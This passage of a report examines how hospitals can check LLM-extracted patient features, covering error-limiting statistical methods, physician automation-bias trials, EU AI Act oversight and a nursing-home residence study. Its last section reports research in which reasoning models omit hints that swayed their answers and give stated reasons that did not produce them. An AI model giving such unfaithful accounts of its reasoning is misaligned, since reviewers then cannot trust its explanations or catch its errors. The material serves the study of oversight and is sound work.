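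These are older models, and judging the slant of a news article is harder than finding a diagnosis in a note, so savings on medical records could be much larger. In the eye surgery study at Columbia, the LLM alone got 5.7% of the values wrong. Even if the uncertainty scores were useless, accepting a random 60% of such values unchecked would leave an error of about 3.4%, low enough to pass the test in the 500-check example. If the LLM were wrong only 3% of the time, experts would usually need to check only the random sample to meet a 5% limit.

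### What a 5% limit allows

An LLM that always answers "no" about a feature present in 2% of patients would pass this test. A sample of 500 would contain about ten patients with the feature, so the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3%, and the team would accept all the LLM's values. An expert who noticed that all ten errors were missed cases would see the problem, but the calculation uses only the number of errors.

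Pooling features can also hide a failure. If a team applies one 5% limit to 20 features together, one feature could be wrong for every patient as long as the other 19 were perfect. The team could run the procedure separately for each feature, but at 500 checks per feature, that would take 10,000 checks, or 167 hours. Each run would also have up to a 5% chance of failing, so on average up to one of the 20 features could exceed its limit. To be 95% confident about all 20, the team would need 99.75% confidence in each. The upper bound for 15 errors in 500 would then rise from 4.3% to 5.1%, above the 5% limit, so the team would have to escalate more values.

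The limit also applies to the whole dataset, including the values experts supplied. If experts supply 90% of the values, half of the remaining 10% could be wrong without breaking a 5% limit. In the political bias test, for example, PAC labeling accepted about 14% of GPT-4o's labels. In the less favourable runs, the errors amounted to about 4% of all articles, so probably between a fifth and a third of the accepted labels were wrong.

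The guarantee assumes that the experts are right, but manual answers can be wrong too, as some were at Mount Sinai. If the experts in the 10,000-value example were wrong on 3% of the 4,000 values they supplied, the true error would be 1.2 percentage points higher than calculated.

Finally, the yes/no version counts all errors equally. In the head injury model, a wrong answer about loss of consciousness matters far more than one about head trauma. A team could fix this by measuring error differently, because the proof works for any measure that can only grow as the team accepts more values. Candès and colleagues tested this on numerical scores of how positive a phrase is. GPT-4o gave a range for each score, and the researchers used its midpoint as the value and its width as the uncertainty. They limited the average squared error, and PAC labeling saved between 16% and 51% of the expert labels,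 depending on how strict the limit was. A hospital could instead measure how far the LLM's values move each patient's estimated risk and limit the average change, though a low average could still hide a few large errors.

### Limiting errors among the accepted values

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies the error limit only to the values the LLM supplied, so that expert labels can't hide the LLM's errors by lowering the overall error rate. Experts check a random sample, and the method uses the LLM's confidence in the errors they find to estimate how many errors any confidence cut-off would let through.

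Suppose experts find 300 errors in 1,000 checked answers, and the LLM's confidence was above 95% for 15 of them. Among 10,000 unchecked answers, about 3,000 are probably wrong, and about 150 of those should have confidence above 95%. If 2,000 of the unchecked answers have confidence that high, about 7.5% of the 2,000 are wrong. That is within a 10% limit, so the team could try a lower cut-off and accept more answers. The full method repeats this calculation for every possible cut-off and picks the one that accepts the most answers within the limit.

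Huang and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of task, including multiple-choice medical exam questions, which are tidier than patient records. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, got 29% of these questions wrong. With a 10% limit on errors among accepted answers, the method accepted 55% of the model's answers, and an average of 9.9% of those were wrong. For a smaller version of the model, which got 40% wrong, the method accepted only 21%. The guarantee is weaker than PAC labeling's in one respect. It limits the average error over many repetitions, so the error in any one dataset can exceed the limit.

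In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) applied the same kind of limit to findings that LLMs extracted from radiology reports. To keep errors among the accepted findings below 10%, the method had to reject 59.3% of GPT-4.1's extractions but only 19.6% of those from Llama-4-Maverick. Both models were overconfident on these reports, and the method rejected every finding in the "uncertain observation" category. A hospital therefore can't assume that one model or document type will reduce expert checking as much as another.

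### Limiting missed cases

Neither of these limits works for a rare feature, because an LLM that always answers "no" could still meet them. A team that cares about missed cases could instead limit the share of the LLM's errors that experts don't review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach. If the LLM missed all 200 patients with a feature and the limit was 10%, the method would aim to have experts review at least 180 of them.

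In the simplest version, an expert reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. Each error found above the threshold raises the threshold sharply, because that error represents many unchecked ones. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. With a 10% error limit and a 5% random check, the rise is 170 times the size of the drop.

The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, but it is weak when errors are few. The share of errors that escape can differ from the target by up to (1/η + 1/γ)/*N*, where γ is the random checking rate, η is a setting that controls how far the threshold moves, and *N* is the expected number of errors. With γ at 0.05 and η at 0.01, the difference can be up to 120/*N*. For 12,000 expected errors that is one percentage point, but for 200 it is 60 points, which makes the guarantee almost worthless.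 Gibbs and colleagues propose a different measure for cases where errors are rare.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also gives priority to limiting the worse mistake. The researchers wanted to find the few valid solutions among many AI-generated answers to mathematical problems. They limited the share of valid solutions that an LLM could reject, then tried to have it reject as many invalid ones as possible, so that experts would have less to read. Their system searches each solution part by part for possible errors, then judges in a separate step whether each one is real and serious. On average, this would leave experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than having the LLM vote repeatedly on whole solutions.

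The same approach could suit a rare medical feature. The LLM would rule out patients who clearly lack it, and experts would read the remaining records. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have the feature, and the LLM wrongly rules out 5% of them and correctly rules out 90% of the others. Experts would read 1,170 records and find 190 of the 200 cases.

Nie and colleagues did not test their system on patient records, and they measured their limit on false rejections without guaranteeing that it holds for new problems. Proving such a limit for a rare feature requires many records. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the LLM rules out fewer than 5% of true cases takes about 60 known cases with no mistakes. If 2% of patients have the feature, finding 60 cases by random sampling would take about 3,000 records.

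Missing information in a summary raises a similar problem. *CARE* (2026) describes software for medical summaries that flags sentences the LLM may have invented and information it may have left out. In a preliminary study, this helped reviewers cover more of the omissions without taking longer.

### When new patients keep arriving

PAC labeling assumes a fixed dataset (*HyPAC*, 2026). If a hospital uses the same cut-off on next year's patients, the guarantee does not apply to their labels.

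In *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026) used an image model to identify cell types on pathology slides. They divided one slide of pancreas tissue, with more than 100,000 cells, into 206 regions. The mix of cell types changed irregularly and sometimes abruptly from one region to the next, so a cut-off that worked in earlier regions could fail in later ones.

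In this method, a pathologist checks a random 10% of the cells in every batch, and software then adjusts the rule for the next batch. In tests on three tissues with a 10% error limit, up to 70% of the cells needed no expert review, and the total error stayed below the limit. The method can also apply the limit separately to each true cell type, which would prevent an LLM from meeting the limit by always answering "no" to a rare feature. The guarantees hold over the long run, so errors could exceed the limit for a while before the software corrects the rule.

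Khosravi and Huo (2026) argue in *Conformal Selective Acting* that a hospital can't wait for the long-run average error rate to fall to an acceptable level, because a cluster of early errors may already have done harm. Their method releases an LLM's answers only once there is strong enough evidence that the error rate among released answers is within a set limit. It normally requires checking every answer, but they also tested a version that checks only a random fraction and gives each check more weight to compensate.

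The test used mathematical problems, an automatic checker and a lenient error limit of 40%:

| | Every answer checked | 10% of answers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait before the first release | 70 answers | 705 answers |
| Answers released | 92.8% | 46.7% |
| Average final error among released answers | 30.7% | 17.8% |
| Runs that broke the limit at some point | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Checking a tenth of the answers made the wait about ten times longer, as the theory predicts. At ten LLM cases a day, as in the sepsis system, the wait would grow from one week to ten. The final error was lower because the method released fewer answers, but the error rate was more likely to exceed the limit during a run. The theory allows some excess while few answers have been released, so these runs do not necessarily contradict it. They suggest a hospital should check every case at first and reduce the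 checking later. However, a fixed rule checked the answers in these runs, and an expert's judgement is less consistent.

### Correcting an estimate instead of the records

A researcher may only need to estimate how common a feature is, without accurate values for each patient. Prediction-powered inference can produce this estimate with fewer expert labels. It measures the LLM's average error in an expert-labeled random sample and subtracts that error from the LLM's result for the whole dataset.

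Suppose an LLM finds a feature in 13.5% of 10,000 patients. Experts check 500 of these patients and find the feature in 10.0%, while the LLM found it in 13.4% of the same 500. Subtracting the 3.4-point difference from 13.5% gives a corrected estimate of 10.1% for all 10,000. With the error rates from the first section's example (90% sensitivity and 95% specificity), the margin of error is about 2.1 points. The 500 expert labels alone would give a margin of about 2.6 points, and the researcher would need about 750 expert labels to reach 2.1 points without the LLM.

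Like Sondhi's correction of a model's weights, this leaves the individual records unchanged. It is enough for a study of how common a disease is, but not for a model that estimates each patient's risk.

Prediction-powered inference can need far fewer expert labels than PAC labeling. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) compares the two methods on a problem that requires only an overall estimate, namely the chance that an AI system will fail in a way its testers have not yet seen. Prediction-powered inference needed 896 correct labels on average, while PAC labeling needed 3,297. PAC labeling needed more than the 3,045 required without any AI labels, because part of its error allowance had to cover the AI labeller's mistakes. However, prediction-powered inference required 8,943 test sessions and PAC labeling only 6,291, so prediction-powered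 inference saves money only when running a session is cheaper than having an expert label it.

### Fifty risk scores for physicians to settle

Teams can also direct experts to likely errors without a formal guarantee. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues did this in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) for MedCalc-Bench, a public test of whether LLMs can calculate 55 medical scores from patient descriptions. The benchmark's creators had used GPT-4 to extract the features from each description and software to calculate the score, so some of the reference answers depended on unchecked LLM-generated features.

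The team first had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro review each of the 1,047 answers in the test set. At least four of the five marked the answer wrong in 279 cases (26.6%). In one case, GPT-4 seemed to have confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a physically impossible value. In another, the benchmark's code had counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice.

Five copies of Gemini then recalculated every score without access to the original answer. Their results were close enough to provide a new answer for 887 cases. The new answer differed from the original by more than 5% in 220 of these, and in another 66 Gemini classified the score as impossible to calculate from the description. These two groups make up 27.3% of the test set.

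Three physicians settled 50 of the cases with large disagreements, usually calculating the score themselves without seeing either answer. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases (74%) and the original in 10 (20%). When their answers showed that Gemini consistently misapplied a scoring rule, the team also corrected cases that the physicians had not reviewed. PAC labeling does not include this kind of correction, in which one expert check could fix many values.

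Ye and colleagues found that the original answers understated the accuracy of leading LLMs by 16 to 23 percentage points. They also trained one copy of a small model on the original answers and another on the corrected answers. The second copy was 13.5 points more accurate on the 50 cases that physicians had settled. A corrected version of the benchmark, MedCalc-Bench Verified, is now the maintained successor, according to *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026).

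The physicians' results do not show how accurate the new answers are overall. The 50 cases were unusually contentious, so the 74% probably understates the accuracy of the rest. But the five copies of Gemini could all misread a scoring rule in the same way, and nobody would notice if the original answer contained the same mistake. Only one physician reviewed each case, and whole-number scores counted as matching if they were within one point, a difference that can change a patient's risk category.

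Physicians did not systematically check the 601 cases where the original and new answers agreed. They could test these by calculating the scores for a random sample of 60. If all 60 were correct, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the 601 were wrong. An expert would still need to check the 160 cases where the copies of Gemini did not agree, since those were the hardest for the LLM.

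## Heart sounds: a trial of whether physicians notice a failing AI

PAC labeling's guarantee holds only if the experts' answers are right. An expert reading a record alone can make a careless mistake, and one who sees the AI's answer first may also be swayed by it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested how well doctors resist this bias when an AI they have reason to trust starts to fail.

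### Forty recordings and four levels of reliability

The 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats through headphones and classified each as normal or abnormal. A screen showed each recording as two kinds of graph, and participants could replay it as often as they liked. The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate, a figure based on a published system.

The researchers edited the AI's advice by hand to control its mistakes. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, always in the same order, and five in each block were abnormal.

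| Block | Correct advice | Normal sounds called abnormal | Abnormal sounds called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the graphs also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that the system was broken.

Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Researchers call the second approach cognitive forcing, because people have to think about the case before they can rely on the AI. The first answers also showed how well these participants did without help.

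With the AI's advice, participants were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. The unaided answers did not get significantly worse, so harder recordings or tiredness are unlikely to explain the drop.

The AI was always wrong in the last block. Because there were only two possible answers, participants agreed with the AI whenever they were wrong, which happened in 42% of cases in that block. They would have made some of these mistakes without the AI, but in the last three blocks they were less accurate with it than without it.

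Schlicker and colleagues suggest judging human oversight by whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and whether they do at least as well as the person alone. Participants did worse than the AI alone when the AI was good (81% against 90%) and worse than a person alone when it was bad.

### Why so few participants noticed

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable.

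The published procedure includes no feedback after each recording, so participants could notice the decline mainly by finding that they disagreed with the AI more often. How easily they could notice this depends on their own skill. The table gives the expected number of disagreements in ten recordings, assuming the participant's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| Person's unaided accuracy | AI 90% accurate | AI 60% accurate | AI 50% accurate | AI 0% accurate |
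|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 95% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 9.5 |

Someone who is right 95% of the time disagrees with the AI nearly three times as often once it starts to fail. A person who is right 60% of the time would barely notice a change and would have little reason to blame the AI for it. Participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts as 3 out of 5 on average.

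They may also have blamed themselves. Among those who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers fell although their accuracy did not. This confidence also fell earlier than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt their own judgement instead of the AI's. They call this finding exploratory, and the declines in confidence and trust differed mostly in timing. Across both groups, confidence after seeing the advice and trust in the AI had each dropped by just under 0.4 points on a five-point scale by the last block.

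### Judging first did not help

Schlicker and colleagues expected participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice to be better at overruling bad advice. In the last block, these participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

This is weak evidence that judging first does harm. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the margin of error on the 12.5-point gap is about 14 points. The result makes a large benefit from judging first unlikely, at least when people can revise their first answer. A hospital could instead keep both answers and send disagreements to a second expert, but the trial did not test that.

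The trial has other limits. Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were more experienced, though experience did not affect the results. Participants could not examine the patients or check their blood pressure or medical history. The AI went from good to useless within 40 recordings, whereas a real system might decline slowly or fail only for some patients. Because the last block combined wrong advice with mismatched graphs, the researchers can't tell how much each contributed.

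### When the AI's output is text

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examined a similar question with written advice. In this randomised trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o and their usual references. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the six patients.

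Doctors with sound advice put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for doctors with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. If the planted errors affected only the diagnoses of the three patients they concerned, doctors with flawed advice were still right about those patients between 54% and 62% of the time. The trial did not measure the harm that wrong diagnoses would have caused.

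Ashoo (2026) writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the training made no difference to automation bias. The trial can't support that claim because it had no untrained group for comparison. It does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to remove the bias.

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied more dangerous errors, in messages to patients. They asked 20 primary care doctors to edit 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four.

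Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's life-threatening diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 doctors flagged it. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% said afterwards that the drafts were safe to use, so reviewers' own impressions are a poor measure of how well they check.

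Planted errors may be harder or easier to spot than those an AI makes by itself. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department where the errors were the AI's own. An open model running on the hospital's own computers drafted discharge documents for 58 children, and clinicians edited 48 of the drafts before signing them.

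| Type of error | In the drafts | Corrected by clinicians | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The samples are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A clinician who has just treated the child will probably notice an invented symptom but may miss a wrongly expanded abbreviation, which can look like ordinary medical language. The trial's assessors found no discrepancy with serious consequences in any of the 117 final records, 59 of which staff had prepared in the usual way. Yesil's headline about missed errors is accurate but leaves out this reassuring result.

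### What makes an error easier to catch

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed a smaller share of the targets they were looking for as targets became more common. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items, and combining several annotators' judgements did not solve the problem.

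This follows from the arithmetic of voting. If each reviewer independently misses 55% of errors, a majority vote of three reviewers misses 57%. If a single objection is enough to trigger a closer look, an error goes unnoticed only when all three reviewers miss it, which happens 17% of the time, but there are more false alarms.

An accurate LLM is hard to check because its errors are rare. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer reads 19 correct values for every wrong one. Sending reviewers only the uncertain values can save time and make errors more common among the values they read. If 500 of 10,000 values are wrong and experts check the 2,000 most uncertain, which include 400 of the errors, one in five of the values they check will be wrong. The other 100 errors would still escape review.

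Time pressure probably matters too, but none of the four experiments with doctors described so far compared different time limits. The heart-sound participants could replay every recording, and the doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient, so automation bias can occur under little time pressure. It is likely to be worse in a busy clinic, as Schlicker and colleagues point out.

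A reviewer also needs enough skill to do the task without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms for signs of cancer. The supposed AI was right about the first ten mammograms and wrong about 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
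|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI was right, so a hospital that tested its reviewers only on correct suggestions would have missed the difference between the groups. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was incorrect.

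Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that when an AI was wrong, its written explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy at diagnosing skin conditions by about 21%. Doctors did not show the same pattern.

Access to the source helps reviewers only if they can determine the correct answer from it. Participants in the heart-sound trial had the recording, but they had to identify any murmurs themselves. A blood test result is already a written value, so a reviewer can compare it with the AI's answer in seconds.

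Omissions are difficult to catch because the AI's output may contain nothing to compare with the source. Levy and colleagues found that people who started from software's suggestions overlooked more of what the software had missed. *For the record*, a review of AI systems that turn speech into medical notes, also concludes that omissions may be especially hard to spot. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites another study with planted errors in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

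Using another LLM as the checker does not solve this. Fox and colleagues gave LLMs pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error, along with a transcript of the consultation. They counted how often the LLMs scored the flawed note lower, which would happen half the time by guessing. The LLMs did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

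Rewording the instructions made little difference. Detection improved when the LLM first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the more sensitive version caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

### How far this applies to checking features

The task in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) comes closest to checking feature values. Participants reviewed values that an AI had filled in from tables of emissions data. Although the task had objectively right answers, their overall accuracy was only 66% to 68%.

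The higher figure came from participants who had to supply the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. This extra work made them less willing to mark values as wrong, so they left more of the AI's errors in place but also wrongly changed fewer correct values. A review screen for medical features has the same trade-off. If a missed error is worse than a false alarm, a team could let reviewers flag a doubtful value with one click and have someone else correct it.

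People with a less favourable view of AI changed more values that were already correct, but they were more accurate overall because they left fewer errors uncorrected. The accuracy of the first three screens had no effect on how people treated the next seven. Early accuracy may therefore matter less than researchers often assume, at least over a short session.

Other results for written records are much better. Clinicians at Mount Sinai were more accurate when they corrected values linked to the source note than when they worked by hand. The eye surgery study at Columbia meets both of Schlicker and colleagues' standards, since the clinician and the LLM together were more accurate than either alone. Review can also remove most serious errors from dictated notes. *For the record* reports that clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8%, presumably the share of notes with at least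 one. This check is unusually easy because the doctor who dictated the note already knows what it should contain.

Ashoo's account of verifying an AI's answer helps explain the difference. The reader has to confirm that the source exists and contains what the AI attributes to it, that the AI has interpreted it correctly, and that the conclusion follows from all the evidence. Ashoo had medical literature in mind, but the same steps apply to patient records. For "Did the patient lose consciousness?", a sentence such as "mother says he passed out for a minute" lets the reviewer confirm all three at once, unless another note contradicts it. For "high-risk surgery", the reviewer may have to weigh the type of operation, the expected blood loss and the patient's condition, and there is no final answer in the source.

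The heart-sound results are therefore a poor guide to how often a clinician will miss a false "yes" about unconsciousness when the relevant sentence is on the screen. They apply better to features that rest on judgement, such as the founder scores for skill relevance, which a reviewer can check only against their own opinion.

Abbreviations fall in between. If a note contains "MS", an LLM may record multiple sclerosis when the doctor meant mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Because "MS" really is in the note, a reviewer who sees it highlighted next to "multiple sclerosis" may accept the error, much as the emergency clinicians accepted most of the wrong expansions. The error is systematic, since the same abbreviation is likely to recur in other patients' notes. Adding a list of the hospital's own abbreviations to the feature definition could correct many records at once. Yesil recommends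 comparing the AI's original drafts with the final records to find errors that reviewers repeatedly leave in. Counting edits would miss these errors because the reviewers didn't change them.

Besides checking single values, reviewers need to notice when the system as a whole gets worse. Participants in the heart-sound trial often corrected the AI's individual mistakes without realising that its overall performance had declined. The same could happen after a software update if five reviewers each correct a few more values than usual and none of them sees the total number of corrections.

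### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices. Whether a model built on LLM-generated features is high-risk depends on its purpose. A system that influences a patient's treatment is far more likely to qualify than a research database.

Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term the article uses. Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

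*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends standard procedures for overriding the AI and screens that explain its output. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* gives the example of software that reads prostate scans and sends uncertain ones to a radiologist. A user who sees a poor image or an implausible result should also send the scan to a radiologist and record the reason.

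As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a hospital needs to check which date applies to its system.

The evidence suggests that awareness of automation bias is not enough. The doctors in Pakistan had trained to evaluate AI output critically, but flawed advice still misled them. Watching for malfunctions is harder, since only six of the 48 participants in the heart-sound trial mentioned the AI's decline without being asked. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the task by monitoring systems with statistical tools, because they can see patterns across many patients that one doctor cannot.

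For LLM-generated features, such monitoring can be simple. Each week, an expert could answer 20 randomly chosen questions from the records without seeing the LLM's answers. If the LLM's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, as the AI's did between the first two blocks of the trial, the expected number of errors among the 20 would rise from two to eight. An alarm set at five errors would have about a 95% chance of detecting the drop in the first week and would go off needlessly in about 4% of normal weeks. This assumes the expert's answers are right. A slow decline takes much more work to detect. Catching a fall from 90% to 85% with the same reliability would take about 470 checks.

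## Long-term care residence: reviewing the model's stated reasons

The AI in the heart-sound trial gave only a verdict, so participants had to judge each recording for themselves. An LLM that reads text can also state its reasons and quote the record, which a reviewer can check. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (Goodman, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on whether a patient had lived in a nursing home or another long-term care facility in the year before admission, a feature that hospitals want but rarely record. Up to half of these facilities' residents carry bacteria that resist several drugs, so hospitals try to screen them on arrival.

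### Accuracy and cost at 13 hospitals

The team used the admission notes of 2,087 patients in Maryland, 1,020 from 12 hospitals in the University of Maryland system and 1,067 from intensive care at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Trained reviewers read each note and recorded a yes or no. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, was given the same notes and produced a yes or no, with a few sentences of reasoning and a quotation.

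| | University of Maryland | Johns Hopkins | Johns Hopkins, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| Specificity | 98% | 93% | 96% |
| Precision | 78% | 40% | 52% |

Precision is low partly because only 5% to 7% of the patients had lived in a facility. Even so, the LLM found far more of them than the hospitals' existing data showed. The field recording where a patient came from identified only 25 of the 76 Maryland patients whom reviewers had marked "yes".

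Goodman and colleagues revised the instructions after reading the LLM's 23 apparent errors at Maryland. Six of the 21 false positives were people in retirement housing who lived independently, and the new instructions specified which kinds of housing count as long-term care.

A person took 2.5 minutes on average to read a note, which cost $0.63 to $0.83 at research assistants' pay of $15 to $20 an hour. The LLM took four to six seconds and cost $0.03 per note. The two hospital systems had 359,601 eligible admissions during the study period. Having people read one note per admission would take about 15,000 hours and cost at least $226,000, compared with about $11,000 for the LLM.

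A hospital could also combine the two by having staff read only the notes that the LLM flags. At Johns Hopkins, the LLM flagged 86 of the 1,067 notes under the revised instructions. Reading those would take 3.6 hours instead of 44.

### Who was wrong in the disputed notes

After the second run at Johns Hopkins, the team reread the 44 notes on which the LLM and the human reviewer disagreed. They decided that the LLM had been right in 37 of them, including 35 of its 41 apparent false positives. This changes the results considerably:

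| | Before rereading | After rereading |
|---|---|---|
| LLM's "yes" answers that were right | 45 of 86 (52%) | 80 of 86 (93%) |
| True cases the LLM found | 45 of 48 (94%) | 80 of 81 (99%) |
| True cases the human reviewers found | 48 of 48, by definition | 46 of 81 (57%) |

By these figures, the human reviewers missed more than 40% of the patients who had lived in a facility. Goodman and colleagues think a likely cause is that only one research assistant read each note at Johns Hopkins.

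The corrected figures may overstate the LLM's performance. Nobody reread the 1,023 notes on which it agreed with the human reviewer, so any patient whom both missed is absent from the table. For this reason, Goodman and colleagues did not adjust their published recall and specificity. They also do not describe hiding the LLM's reasons from the people who reread the disputed notes, so those reasons may have influenced the verdicts.

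### Is the passage real, and does it support the answer?

A reviewer can ask whether the passage quoted in a rationale exists, whether it supports the answer, and whether the answer depended on it. Goodman and colleagues compared 117 rationales with the notes. All the quotations were accurate, and the reviewers found no factual errors, although one rationale included the assumption that an injury had happened at home, which the note only implied.

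Of these rationales, 67 came from disputed notes. The LLM's answer still counted as wrong in about 30 of those, the 23 at Maryland and the seven at Johns Hopkins that rereading did not overturn. Each wrong answer came with a genuine quotation. Software can confirm that a quoted passage exists, as in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, but a match is weak evidence that the answer is right.

A reviewer has to read the quoted evidence to judge whether it supports the LLM's conclusion. In one case, the LLM quoted a note that a patient was "found by caregiver this am with some confusion" and concluded that she had probably been in a facility. Caregivers also work in private homes, so the quotation does not establish this. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* gives an older example from medical literature, in which an LLM cited a source about one type of defibrillator for a claim about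 another type.

A rationale can also leave out evidence against the answer. For another patient, the LLM answered "yes" because the allergy list cited a "rehab medication report". The same note also recorded that she had a caretaker living with her at home, but the rationale did not mention this. She may have been in rehabilitation earlier in the year, but a reviewer needs both passages to judge the answer.

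This limits how much time rationales can save. Goodman and colleagues reported that rationales were much faster to read than full notes, but they did not time the reading. A reviewer who reads only the rationale saves time but cannot see what it omits from the notes.

### Did the stated reason produce the answer?

In the Maryland study, the model's written reasons probably did not produce its answers. The instructions put the yes or no before the reasoning. An LLM writes its output in order, so if it followed this format, it gave its answer before explaining it. Putting the reasoning first would allow it to affect the answer, but a reader still could not tell whether it had.

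Researchers test a model's stated reasons by adding an influence to the prompt and checking whether the reasons mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version of this test. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a note that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to the professor's option, the researchers check whether its stated reasoning mentions the professor.

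Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested models that write out their reasoning at length before answering. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention hints that had influenced them, with disclosure rates as low as 25% for some types of hint.

A model may disclose less in the explanation a user sees than in the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that a keyword search found hints acknowledged in 87.5% of the preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. A review screen that shows only the final rationale could therefore hide most of the disclosures. The exact figures warrant some caution because a model can mention a hint that did not affect its answer.

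Researchers disagree about what an unmentioned hint proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues from tests on small models that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If so, a low disclosure rate does not mean that the rest of the reasoning is invented, but the reader still did not learn about something that changed the answer.

Another approach is to alter the model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after someone corrupts a key step, it probably wasn't relying on that step. Faithfulness varied with the model and the task, so a hospital can't apply a rate measured on exam questions to admission notes.

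A reviewer checking a factual feature can often ignore what led the LLM to its answer. If the note says that the patient came from a nursing home, "yes" is correct regardless. The cause matters for the patients nobody checks. Suppose the LLM answers "yes" because a patient is 88 and frail, then finds a sentence about a nursing home to quote. The value is right, but answering on that basis will produce false positives among frail people who live at home. Three of the false positives at Maryland fit this pattern, since the notes said that the patients needed help with daily activities but did not mention a facility. The cause matters even more for subjective founder scores, because no passage can show whether they are right.

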